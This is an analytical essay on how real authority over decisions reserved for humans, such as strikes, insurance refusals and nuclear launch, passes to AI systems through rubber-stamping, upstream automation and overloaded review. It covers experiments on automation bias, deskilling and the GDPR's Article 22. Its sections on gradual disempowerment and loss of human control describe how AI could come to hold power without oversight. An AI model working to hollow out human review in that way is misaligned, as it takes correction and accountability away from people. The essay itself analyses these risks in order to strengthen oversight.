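# How decisions reserved for humans pass to AI while the rules stay in place

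## Reserved decisions and how authority can leave them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help people make decisions in government, medicine, business and the armed forces, and lawmakers, commanders and companies have responded by reserving some decisions for humans. A reserved decision is one that a law, policy or public commitment requires a human, not an AI system, to make. The example diplomats have argued over most is firing a weapon at a person. Several American states also require a licensed clinician, rather than software alone, to make an insurer's decision to refuse payment for a treatment as unnecessary. The gravest example is launching a nuclear weapon, which the presidents of the United States and China agreed in 2024 should stay under human control.

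People want decisions reserved for humans because a human can notice when a case is unusual and can answer for the result. The phrase "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 introduced in a 2013 report on British weapons, is an attempt to describe what such rules should secure. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that control requires more than the right to operate a machine. The people in charge must also understand how the system reaches its output and be able to intervene effectively, and others must be able to trace responsibility back to them. Liu and Xu concede that "meaningful human control" has no generally agreed definition and does not yet appear in international humanitarian law. A rule can therefore reserve a decision for a human without giving that person the understanding or the means to make it, and an AI system can come to determine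 the outcome while everyone follows the rule.

### Formal and real authority

Economists described this gap long before anyone applied the idea to AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Its examples come from companies. Shareholders have formal rights over a board of directors, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives in turn often approve whatever projects the divisions below them propose.

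Their model has two parties. A principal holds the right to choose among several projects, and an agent investigates the projects and proposes one. Neither knows at the outset what each project would yield. The principal finds out with probability *E*, which rises with the effort she puts in, and the agent finds out with probability *e*. Her best project is worth *B* to her. The agent's favourite is worth only α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. If she has informed herself, she picks what she wants and the agent's proposal makes no difference. If she has not, she does best to accept the proposal, because a blind choice could land on something much worse. Her expected payoff is therefore

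*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α*B* − *g*(*E*)

with *g*(*E*) as the cost of her effort. The term *E·B* covers the cases in which she decides. The term (1 − *E*)·*e*·α*B* covers the cases in which the agent decides in effect, although the formal choice is still hers.

The principal's effort to learn the payoffs for herself depends on how much she gains by knowing them, which in the model is (1 − α*e*)*B*. Suppose α is 0.9, so that the agent's interests run close to hers, and the agent comes up with a proposal half of the time. She then gains 0.55*B* from knowing the payoffs. If the agent always has a proposal, she gains only 0.1*B*, and she cuts her effort to match. The more capable and trustworthy the adviser, the less she gains by checking the advice, so she rubber-stamps proposals without being lazy or confused. Psychologists have documented a further reason for rubber-stamping, automation bias,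 which is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, but rubber-stamping would occur without it.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, two common conditions, overload and urgency, make real authority more likely to pass to subordinates. A principal with many subordinates divides her attention among them, so she learns less about each proposal and endorses more bad ones. They model urgency with a product that will soon be obsolete, so each day spent investigating reduces the profit. The shorter the product's life, the less she investigates, and if the subordinate's interests are close enough to hers, she approves without looking at all.

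Most of this analysis still applies when the principal is a human reviewer and the agent is an AI system. The main exception is the agent's initiative, which much of the 1997 paper concerns. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him will put less work into finding good projects, but software does not respond this way. α can also fall below 1 even if the software has no private interests, as long as a vendor or an employer chose an objective that differs from the one the rule was meant to protect. A footnote in the paper adds a qualification that is important for AI. When some options would do the principal real harm and the agent can supply evidence that she is able to verify, she can use her formal right to demand that evidence and approve only once it has excluded the harmful options. Formal authority therefore keeps some force when the reviewer can insist on reasons she can check,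 but a bare risk score does not provide such reasons.

Real authority is harder to measure than to define. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often the principal overrules the agent. For AI, this is the override rate, the share of machine recommendations that the human reviewer rejects or changes. Aghion and Tirole also warn that agents hold back proposals they expect to fail, and software trained on a reviewer's past approvals could produce a similar effect. A low override rate can therefore reflect either excellent advice or nominal review, in which a human records an approval that had little chance of changing the outcome.

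### Four stages, one of them guarded

Breaking a decision into stages shows where an AI system can enter it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that people and machines share into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage separately, to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic. An older, widely used scale gave the whole machine a single rating out of ten levels, which hid differences between stages. The three examples divide into the four stages as follows.

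| Stage | Firing a weapon | Refusing medical care | Launching a nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Camera footage, intercepted calls | The claim and the patient's records | Satellite and radar signals |
| Analysing it | Matching a person or vehicle to a type of target | Comparing the treatment with the insurer's criteria | Judging whether an attack is under way |
| Selecting a decision | Strike or hold fire | Pay or refuse | Launch or wait |
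| Carrying it out | Release of the weapon | The letter and the withheld payment | Transmission of the order, then the launch itself |

Rules that reserve a decision for humans usually cover only the choice itself, such as requiring that a clinician be the one to refuse a claim or an officer the one to approve a strike. Such a rule doesn't stop an organisation from automating the gathering of records, the scoring of the case and the dispatch of the letter. If it automates all of these, a human still makes the decision, but in a different way, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, as Parasuraman and his co-authors stressed. For example, a clinician who used to read the file now reads a summary of it.

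Work done before a decision can shape it, even when a person makes the final choice. In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, a paper on software design, Tan (2026) describes a decision by its options, the available information and the criterion for judging among the options. One decision dominates another if its outcome fixes any of these for the other. Tan's examples are technical, such as a choice of storage architecture that determines which algorithms a program can use, but the relation also holds for people. Software that picks the five targets shown on an officer's screen fixes the officer's options. Software that writes a clinician's summary fixes her information, and a threshold that marks a claim as doubtful partly fixes her criterion. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, makes a similar point about schools, welfare agencies and employers. Once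 an institution relies on a system that turns need into a predicted cost or merit into a score, the system shapes what looks realistic before anyone makes the final decision. A person with full formal authority may weigh the evidence differently as a result.

Policy documents tend to describe the human's place with a different image, a loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a human approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. Aghion and Tirole's "contingent delegation" closely resembles the on-the-loop arrangement. The agent starts a project without prior approval, and the principal can halt it later, at a cost. She will halt it only if the loss from letting it run exceeds the cost of stopping, so smaller errors stand even when the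 arrangement works properly.

These labels describe who approves and who can interrupt, but not who gathered and analysed the information. They also describe the formal arrangement, which can differ from practice. An officer who approves every proposal within seconds is formally in the loop, but may add little compared with a fully automatic system.

Six mechanisms can move real authority to AI while the rule stays the same. With framed options, an AI system draws up the choices, and the human picks from a list that already excludes most of what was possible. Narrow definitions count only the last formal act as the "decision", so the rule does not cover the steps leading up to it. Exceptions for speed let the system act alone whenever a human would be too slow, which can become the usual case when opponents or markets move faster. In upstream automation, AI produces the information or options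 on which a human decision rests. In overloaded review, reviewers have so many cases, or so little time for each, that approval is the only workable answer. Lastly, a pilot that relaxed the ordinary rule for a limited period can become the organisation's normal practice. The mechanisms overlap, since a list of options is also an upstream product, and several can affect one decision at once.

### Erosion and open change

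Erosion is a shift of real authority from humans to AI while the rule reserving the decision stays in force. Open change is the published repeal or rewriting of the rule. When a legislature removes a clause requiring a clinician's judgment, its records show the date, the text and who voted for it, so opponents know what to campaign against. Erosion leaves less evidence, consisting of software purchases, staffing levels and perhaps a memorandum on what counts as a decision.

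Some cases are hard to classify as either open change or erosion. A ministry that publishes an exception to its own rule has changed the rule openly, but only as far as the exception's wording goes. Erosion begins if officers then use the exception so often that the rule rarely applies. A rule can also be so narrow from the start that AI can take over most of what the public thought it covered without anyone reinterpreting it.

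In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, a principal often gains when real authority shifts to a better-informed agent. She should hand over the formal right as well when the decision matters little to her or when she can trust the agent. She should keep it when the decision matters greatly to her and the agent's interests diverge from hers. For most societies, killing, refusing treatment and nuclear launch are decisions of this second kind, which is presumably why someone reserved them. Through erosion, real authority over these decisions can also pass to an agent without anyone having considered how much they matter or whether the agent can be trusted.

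### Why small steps matter for catastrophic risk

Some people who worry about catastrophic outcomes from AI propose banning the delegation of a few critical decisions to AI, with nuclear launch as the standard example. The list would be short, the wording would be simple, and rival states might agree to the ban without agreeing on much else about AI. But a ban works by identifying breaches, and human authority over these decisions may erode without one.

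Suppose an insurer obeys a rule that a doctor must make every refusal. In the first year it buys software to collect the records. Later the software summarises them, then suggests an answer, then drafts the refusal letter for signature. Meanwhile, management gradually raises the number of cases each doctor handles per hour. A doctor still signs every refusal. An inspector arriving on any given day would find the rule in force, but would struggle to say which purchase or staffing decision had moved the choice away from the doctors. The same process could occur in a nuclear command. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of such risks, makes a similar point about society as a whole. It attributes gradual loss of control to the deep integration of many AI systems, rather than to one agent acting through a single defining event.

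*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this worry. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well partly because of deliberate action, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. The second reason is easy to miss because it has always been present. A government needs taxpayers, and it needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. As AI takes over the work, these systems depend less on people and so face less pressure to give them what they want. The paper cites states that live on oil revenue, which rely less on their citizens and have less reason to listen to them.

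Competition drives the change, and no AI system needs to rebel or deceive anyone for it to happen. Firms and governments that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that do not. When people lose influence in one sphere, they lose it more easily in others, because economic power shapes policy and policy protects economic power. Eventually people can no longer direct resources or outcomes, possibly not even to secure their own survival.

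Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder stage in which politicians still ostensibly decide, but turn to AI for advice on what laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is. Human review of the AI's work may also depend on more AI. Among possible remedies, they list rules that mandate human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect these to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value such a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and companies may delegate to AI even if doing so violates the spirit or letter of the law. Their argument relies on incentives and historical analogy, and it depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role. They do not claim to have measured the process, and they call for metrics that would, including the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make.

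The main objection is that institutions notice drift and correct it. Jedlička (2026) makes a sociological case for this in *Why do we need social singularity?* As he reads them, Kulveit and colleagues allow only for feedback that reinforces the risk, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that people who feel threatened organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He also thinks a uniform worldwide slide looks unlikely because countries differ; the European Union, for example, regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. He expects conflict, without promising that it will end well, and grants that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived.

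Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this, and reply that the state, the market and culture can check one another only if the checking happens to favour people, and that the same incentives act on all three at once. A rescue can also move the problem from one institution to another. If the state supports citizens whose labour no longer pays, they come to depend on it and lose the leverage they had as taxpayers. This reply somewhat weakens the hope that one institution will save the others. It does not show that institutions would fail to see what was happening, and on that question the historical cases support Jedlička.

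They favour him less clearly when the thing to be noticed is the erosion of a reserved decision. A patient who receives a refusal signed by a doctor cannot see how long the doctor looked at it, whereas a weaver could see the loom. Correction also requires that someone can still undo the arrangement. Tan's paper separates who executes a decision from who may change the decider, and the second matters more here. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a path to permanent disempowerment in which consequential authority passes to AI, meaningful human agency erodes, and realistic means of restoring it disappear. They insist that each step needs its own evidence, and that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment while people keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

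The chances of correction probably vary a great deal between reserved decisions. Insurers refuse care in large numbers, and each refusal gives a patient a reason to appeal, creates a file that a court can order the company to produce, and sometimes attracts a journalist's interest. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is no comparable series of launch decisions to audit. If the real choice had moved into the warning software, the signs would be in exercises and procurement papers that few outsiders see.

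## Experiments on people who approve a machine's advice

Aghion and Tirole's model explains why a person with the final say might stop checking good advice. To find out whether people do stop, researchers have run experiments in which they plant errors in the advice and count how many the reviewer lets through.

The classic studies tested professional pilots in flight simulators. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, reports that some pilots failed to act on a problem because the system had missed it, while others followed a faulty prompt without cross-checking. Error rates reached about 55% in scenarios where the pilots had the information to catch the mistake. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2017 medical experiment by Lyell and co-authors in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when the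 software wrongly indicated that a drug did not suit the patient.

Researchers generally use the term automation bias only for cases like these, in which the machine is wrong. People can also accept correct advice without checking it, but the result doesn't reveal that they did.

### Hiring and lending with biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington and Indiana University tested whether people would pass on a machine's racial bias. They recruited 528 usable participants in the United States through an online platform, who screened applicants for 16 occupations, half of them high-status (such as nurse practitioner) and half low-status (such as housekeeper). In each trial a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and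 the other two were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, included to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Anyone who chose three qualified people therefore had to favour one race by two to one, and the researchers recorded which.

Every participant made the first choice without advice. In later trials, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI system, which favoured neither race, favoured one moderately, or recommended candidates of only one race. To set the moderate level, the researchers had three real language models rank résumés, then copied or reversed the models' preferences.

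Without advice, participants chose a white majority for high-status jobs about 49% of the time, and neutral advice made no difference. The figure rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white ones. When the AI was moderately biased, the figures were 75% and 25%, which did not differ significantly from the AI's own rates. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates for high-status jobs after the AI had recommended only non-white ones.

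These participants were not professional recruiters choosing future colleagues. The researchers had also matched the qualified résumés so closely that the advice was often the only reason to prefer one candidate over another. Reviewers with stronger reasons of their own would probably follow a machine less closely, so 90% is best read as an upper estimate. The strength of the design is that the team varied the advice while keeping the résumés comparable, so they could measure how the advice affected people's choices.

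*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and Charisi, 2025) describes a study of hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The team recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from an AI system that the team had designed to be fair, others from a generic system that discriminated. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals took the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased.

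The Commission unit behind the study has described this result in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers had "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow the AI's advice whether or not its designers had aimed for fairness. Both descriptions can be true. If each decision was a choice between two applicants, chance alone would produce agreement half of the time, so 55% would mean that the advice changed relatively few decisions. It did change some, since the fair system reduced gender bias.

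On either reading, the professionals did not single out the discriminatory advice for rejection, although lawmakers hope human checks will do this. They seem to have kept more real authority than the participants in the American experiment, but their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system.

### Judging before or after the machine

Public offices usually show officials the machine's answer first. In Catalonia's prisons, for example, a program named RisCanvi estimates an inmate's risk of reoffending, and an official then confirms or modifies the estimate. Agudo and colleagues based two experiments on this sequence to test whether the order matters.

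In the first experiment, 150 Spaniards read witness testimony about three crimes and rated the probability that each defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. About half saw the verdict of a fictitious AI system before giving their own judgment, and the rest judged first. The AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. On the third case, 66% of the people who judged first agreed with the testimony, compared with 37% of those who saw the AI's verdict first.

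But judging first did not make the final decisions significantly more accurate. When the people who had judged first saw the wrong verdict and had to confirm or modify it, the share who were right fell to 43%, compared with 34% among people who saw the advice first.

When participants could confirm or change the machine's answer, only 25 of the 150 endorsed its mistake. Another 58 gave the answer that the testimony supported, so the remaining 67 must have chosen "medium". By the usual count those 67 overrode the machine, although its error had evidently pulled some of them away from the right answer. An override rate can therefore understate a machine's influence as well as exaggerate it.

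A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100, again found that wrong advice shifted people's own judgments. When the testimony pointed to innocence, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and people who had seen the machine's mistaken answer put it at 28. When the testimony pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Correct advice helped less reliably. In the first experiment, 63% of those who saw it early were right on both of the cases the machine had judged correctly, against 35% of those who judged first, but this difference disappeared in the second experiment. Agudo and colleagues conclude that people should probably decide first and use the machine as a second opinion.

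Experiments on risk scores for defendants had already suggested that it matters whether people make their own judgment before or after seeing the machine's advice. In a 2019 study that Agudo and colleagues summarise, Green and Chen asked people to estimate how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Participants who made an estimate before seeing the algorithm's score and again afterwards were more accurate than those who saw the score first or never saw it. The same year, Grgic-Hlaca and co-authors also collected predictions first, then showed participants a program's output and its accuracy of 68%, and participants seldom changed their minds.

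In another experiment, Green and Chen found that people followed the algorithm more readily when it rated Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. Such reviewers' approval is more than nominal because they do influence the outcome, but they do so by accepting or rejecting the machine's advice according to their own prejudice.

All these participants were volunteers in simulations, and most had no legal training. Officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, according to a report cited by Agudo and colleagues, who could not explain why the officials agreed so much more often than their own participants. One plausible reason is that an official who changes RisCanvi's estimate needs a second person to validate the change, so agreeing takes less work.

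### What an agreement rate can and cannot show

Simple arithmetic shows that the 3.2% figure alone is not enough to tell whether the Catalan officials are passive. The program's record does strengthen the suspicion that they are, since only about two in ten of the inmates it classes as high risk go on to reoffend.

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers override 20 of its answers, correcting 15 errors and introducing 5 new ones. They agree with the machine in 98% of cases, and 100 − 15 + 5 = 90 errors remain.

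Another office could report the same 98% with a machine that errs in only 20 cases and reviewers who catch every error. A third could have the original machine and reviewers who override 20 cases at random. About 2 of those overrides would correct real errors, and the other 18 would introduce new ones.

| Office | Machine's errors | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Agreement | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
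| Original example | 100 | 15 | 5 | 98% | 90 |
| Accurate machine, alert reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| Original machine, random overrides | 100 | 2 | 18 | 98% | 116 |

A manager who saw only the agreement rate could not tell these offices apart. Checking the overrides against the right answers would show the difference, but for many reserved decisions nobody learns the right answer in time, or at all. When an insurer refuses a treatment, for instance, no one sees how the patient would have fared with it.

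An auditor can measure the machine's influence without knowing the right answers, by altering its advice and counting the share of decisions that change. Suppose she gives 100 closed files to one group of reviewers with the machine's original answers, and the same files to a comparable group with those answers reversed. If 95 of the final decisions differ between the groups, the machine's answers are determining the outcomes and the reviewers are only signing them. If 10 differ, the reviewers are mostly working from the files.

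In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues on hiring for high-status jobs, reversing the AI's racial preference lowered the probability that people chose a majority of white candidates from 90% to 9%.

Reversing a machine's advice to see whether outcomes change has weaknesses as a test. Reversed advice contains more blatant mistakes than a machine normally makes, so reviewers may catch those and still miss subtle ones. Reversing live advice about a patient would be unethical, so the test is limited to closed files and exercises, where people may be more alert than in routine work. A large share of changed outcomes shows that the machine holds the real authority, but not that the reviewers are wrong to defer to it.

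### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A person who reviews a machine's work needs to know how to do that work, and people learn and keep that skill through practice. The World Economic Forum article argues that oversight weakens as automation improves, because machines take over the work that gives people this practice. If this is right, oversight becomes harder to restore the longer it has been weakened, since an organisation that wants to return a decision to its staff may find that they can no longer make it well.

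The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021 and then used it only on some dates. The team compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without the software in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

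This does not prove that the doctors lost skill. Nobody randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, and other things could have changed between the two periods. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) notes that the patients' sex and use of sedation differed between the periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for these differences as far as they could. Zhou also notes that they did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, stayed the same.

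The speed of the change is another reason for caution. The doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and it seems unlikely that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma within a few months. They may have changed their habits. Someone used to software marking suspicious spots may search less hard when it is off. Zhou mentions an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when they used detection software. The cause hardly matters to a patient examined without the software, but a habit should be easier to restore than a skill.

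A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the team removed it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases, which is essentially no change. The seven inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, their last rate was no better than their first, so the software had helped them while they used it but had not given them lasting skill.

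The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. An odds ratio below 1 here means that doctors were less likely to find something after using AI than before. It was 0.69 in Poland (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 for the experienced Norwegians (0.76 to 1.12). The intervals overlap, so a modest loss is compatible with both. The studies also counted different things, and the Polish doctors kept switching between aided and unaided days, while the Norwegians stopped using the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal, which seems about right.

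Colonoscopy may be a mild test, because the doctor still practices steering the camera and examining the bowel while the software is on. A clinician who only signs refusals drafted by software gets much less practice and could lose more skill. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports his own research that comes closer to that situation. Assistance that supplied direct answers, instead of supporting people's deliberation, was associated with growing reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

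### Accuracy and authority

There is a serious argument, however, that deference often improves decisions. If the machine is right more often than the reviewer, a reviewer who defers will make fewer mistakes than one who insists on her own judgment. In yes-or-no cases, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right. That condition becomes harder to meet as machines improve. If a machine is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who overrides it at random will be wrong, on average, in 99 overrides out of 100. To reduce errors, she must be able to tell which cases the machine got wrong.

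People are not always able to correct a machine's large errors. *Putting a human in the loop* reports an experiment in which participants could adjust a system's estimates of how well people had performed, expressed as percentiles. Having human monitors increased uptake of the system but made its results less accurate. The monitors adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors but only 60% of those with large errors, which were at least 26 percentiles from the truth. When they made adjustments, they changed the estimates with smaller errors by an average of 11.3 percentiles and those with large errors by 9.6. Even if every adjustment to a large error had been in the right direction, those estimates would still have been off by more than 16 percentiles on average. The experimenters concluded that the monitors had failed as an "emergency brake", the role most advocates of human oversight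 intend for them.

There is medical evidence that following a machine's suggestions can help. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with detection software and 36.7% without it. At Zhou's own institution, however, the rates were 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without, and the unit stopped using it. The software only points to places that deserve a closer look, so the gain in the trials is better evidence for assisting doctors than for handing the decision to a machine.

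An organisation can use accuracy to judge whether its reviewers would make fewer mistakes by deferring to the machine, as long as people agree on what counts as a mistake and mistakes are eventually discovered. For example, a pathologist can check whether an adenoma is present. Many reserved decisions are partly like this, and where they are, a reviewer who overrides a more accurate machine out of pride does harm.

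But an accuracy figure does not show who holds real authority. A reviewer who always follows the machine has the same influence on the outcome whether the machine is excellent or poor. Accuracy also depends on a standard that somebody chose. Software could accurately predict which claims an insurer's doctors refused in the past without identifying which patients needed the treatment. Agudo and colleagues make a related point about courts, whose decisions have to be fair and open to correction as well as accurate.

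In the hiring experiment, measuring participants' accuracy would have revealed almost nothing about the machine's influence, because four of the five candidates could do the job. A participant could follow the most biased version of the machine, choose three able people and make no mistake that an employer would notice. Across hundreds of such choices, the machine's preference still largely determined which race got most of the interviews.

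## What counts as a decision in Europe's ban and New York's hiring law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. It covers lending, hiring, insurance and most other dealings between a person and an institution, making it one of the broadest rules anywhere that reserve decisions for humans. Its protection depends on how courts and companies read the words "decision" and "solely", because it applies only to a decision based solely on automated processing. A bank that treats a credit score as mere preparation, or has an employee confirm each refusal, can argue that Article 22 does not apply. The reach of New York City's law on hiring software similarly depends on how a different phrase is read.

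### How "solely" came into the law

France included an early version of the rule in its data protection law of January 1978. Courts could not use an automated profile of a person at all when assessing that person's behaviour. Public offices and private companies could rely on such a profile, even heavily, as long as it was not the only basis for their decision.

Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the weaker version to the other member states. It gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated them, for instance their creditworthiness or performance at work. The European Commission's reasons for proposing the article fitted the stronger version better. The Commission worried that human decision-makers would give a computer's answer too much weight because it looked objective, but the word "solely"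 excluded most decisions in which humans took part.

The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and kept the word. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene and to contest the result. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

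Read literally, Europe's ban on "solely" automated decisions doesn't apply when a human takes part. If a lender's software refuses 500 applications a day and a clerk confirms each refusal, the clerk has less than a minute per application in an eight-hour day. The decisions are no longer solely automated in the everyday sense of the word, even though the clerk may never have changed an outcome.

The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national privacy authorities until 2018, said in guidelines that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. For the decision to fall outside the rule, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data. The Working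 Party also said that companies should record how far humans are involved, and at what stage, when they assess a system's risks.

These criteria exclude a clerk who confirms everything, but they are less helpful with one who changes two refusals in every hundred. An organisation chart can show her authority and a training record can suggest her competence, but neither shows how much she influences the result. The guidelines set no minimum time per case or override rate. A fixed override rate would be a poor test anyway, since a company could meet it by having staff reverse a few answers at random.

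Schwemer and Koivisto raise a more general doubt in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), an essay on EU technology law. They argue that European lawmakers repeatedly rely on a human as the safeguard against automation without establishing what that human contributes, so the involvement may be symbolic. They also object to the assumption that a human's judgment is better because it is human, which can keep well-designed software from improving bad practices. They want lawmakers to ask where in a process human involvement is necessary, and to test its quality and timing instead of presuming that it works.

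Under the EU's rules for online platforms, a platform may remove a post automatically and has to involve qualified staff only once the user complains. Schwemer and Koivisto note that requiring human review at one stage implies that everything before that stage may be automated.

### Sorting before anyone reads the file

In their 2021 article *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale point out that institutions rarely decide in one step. Software may sort people into groups, staff may examine some of the groups, and a manager may make the final choice. Article 22 refers to "a decision" as if there were only one, but whether a human was involved depends on which step a court looks at.

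An employer might receive 1,000 applications for a post, use software to reject 800, and have recruiters read the other 200 carefully before inviting 20 people to an interview. If the decision is whom to hire, humans made it with care, but if each applicant is a separate decision, software alone made 800 of the 1,000. The employer could truthfully describe its process as human-led even though no human reviewed most of the applications.

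Binns and Veale describe this selective automation, in which a process has adequate human input in general but not for a particular group. They also ask how to judge whether a step is significant. A sorting score could exclude any applicant, but it makes no difference to one whom the recruiters would have rejected anyway. If only actual effects count, nobody can tell whether Article 22 protects an applicant until the process is over, but counting potential effects would bring a great deal of routine sorting under the rule. An early automated step can also influence how a later reviewer sees the options. Binns and Veale conclude that courts and regulators would find it hard to interpret the rule clearly, fairly and consistently across realistic cases.

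An applicant whom software rejects without human review has a strong claim under Article 22, and the recital's example of online recruiting supports it. The case is harder if the software ranks all 1,000 applicants instead of rejecting 800, and recruiters may open any file. They start at the top and stop when they have enough good candidates, which happens at about the 200th file. At three minutes a file, reading 200 takes 10 hours, while reading all 1,000 would take 50.

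The software has now rejected nobody, and a recruiter with full authority could have read each of the 800 files, but the result for those applicants is the same as before. The ranking and the employer's choice of how many recruiter hours to pay for together excluded them, and neither looks much like a decision about any one person.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, first interpreted Article 22 in a December 2023 ruling about credit scores. The case involved SCHUFA, a private German company that collects data about consumers and calculates the probability that each will meet future payment commitments. SCHUFA sells this information to banks and other businesses but grants no loans itself. A woman identified in the records only as OQ had failed to get a loan after a lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA.

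She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors it had used and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

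SCHUFA's defence relied on a narrow definition of a decision. If only the bank's signature on the refusal counts, whatever SCHUFA does beforehand is preparation and falls outside Article 22. The Wiesbaden court doubted this because, in its experience, the score normally determined whether and on what terms the lender would contract with the consumer.

The CJEU held that Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the judges noted that the article covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects, and that the recital allows a decision to "include a measure". They concluded that the term was broad enough to include calculating a credit score. The automated calculation clearly met the second condition.

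For the third condition, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The judges supported this reading by arguing that if the score were only preparation, companies could circumvent Article 22, even though software produced the score and it largely settled the outcome. The consumer could also be left without the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that people subject to automated decisions have a right to receive. SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information, because it would have made no decision. The bank might owe it but could not supply it, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA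 calculates its scores.

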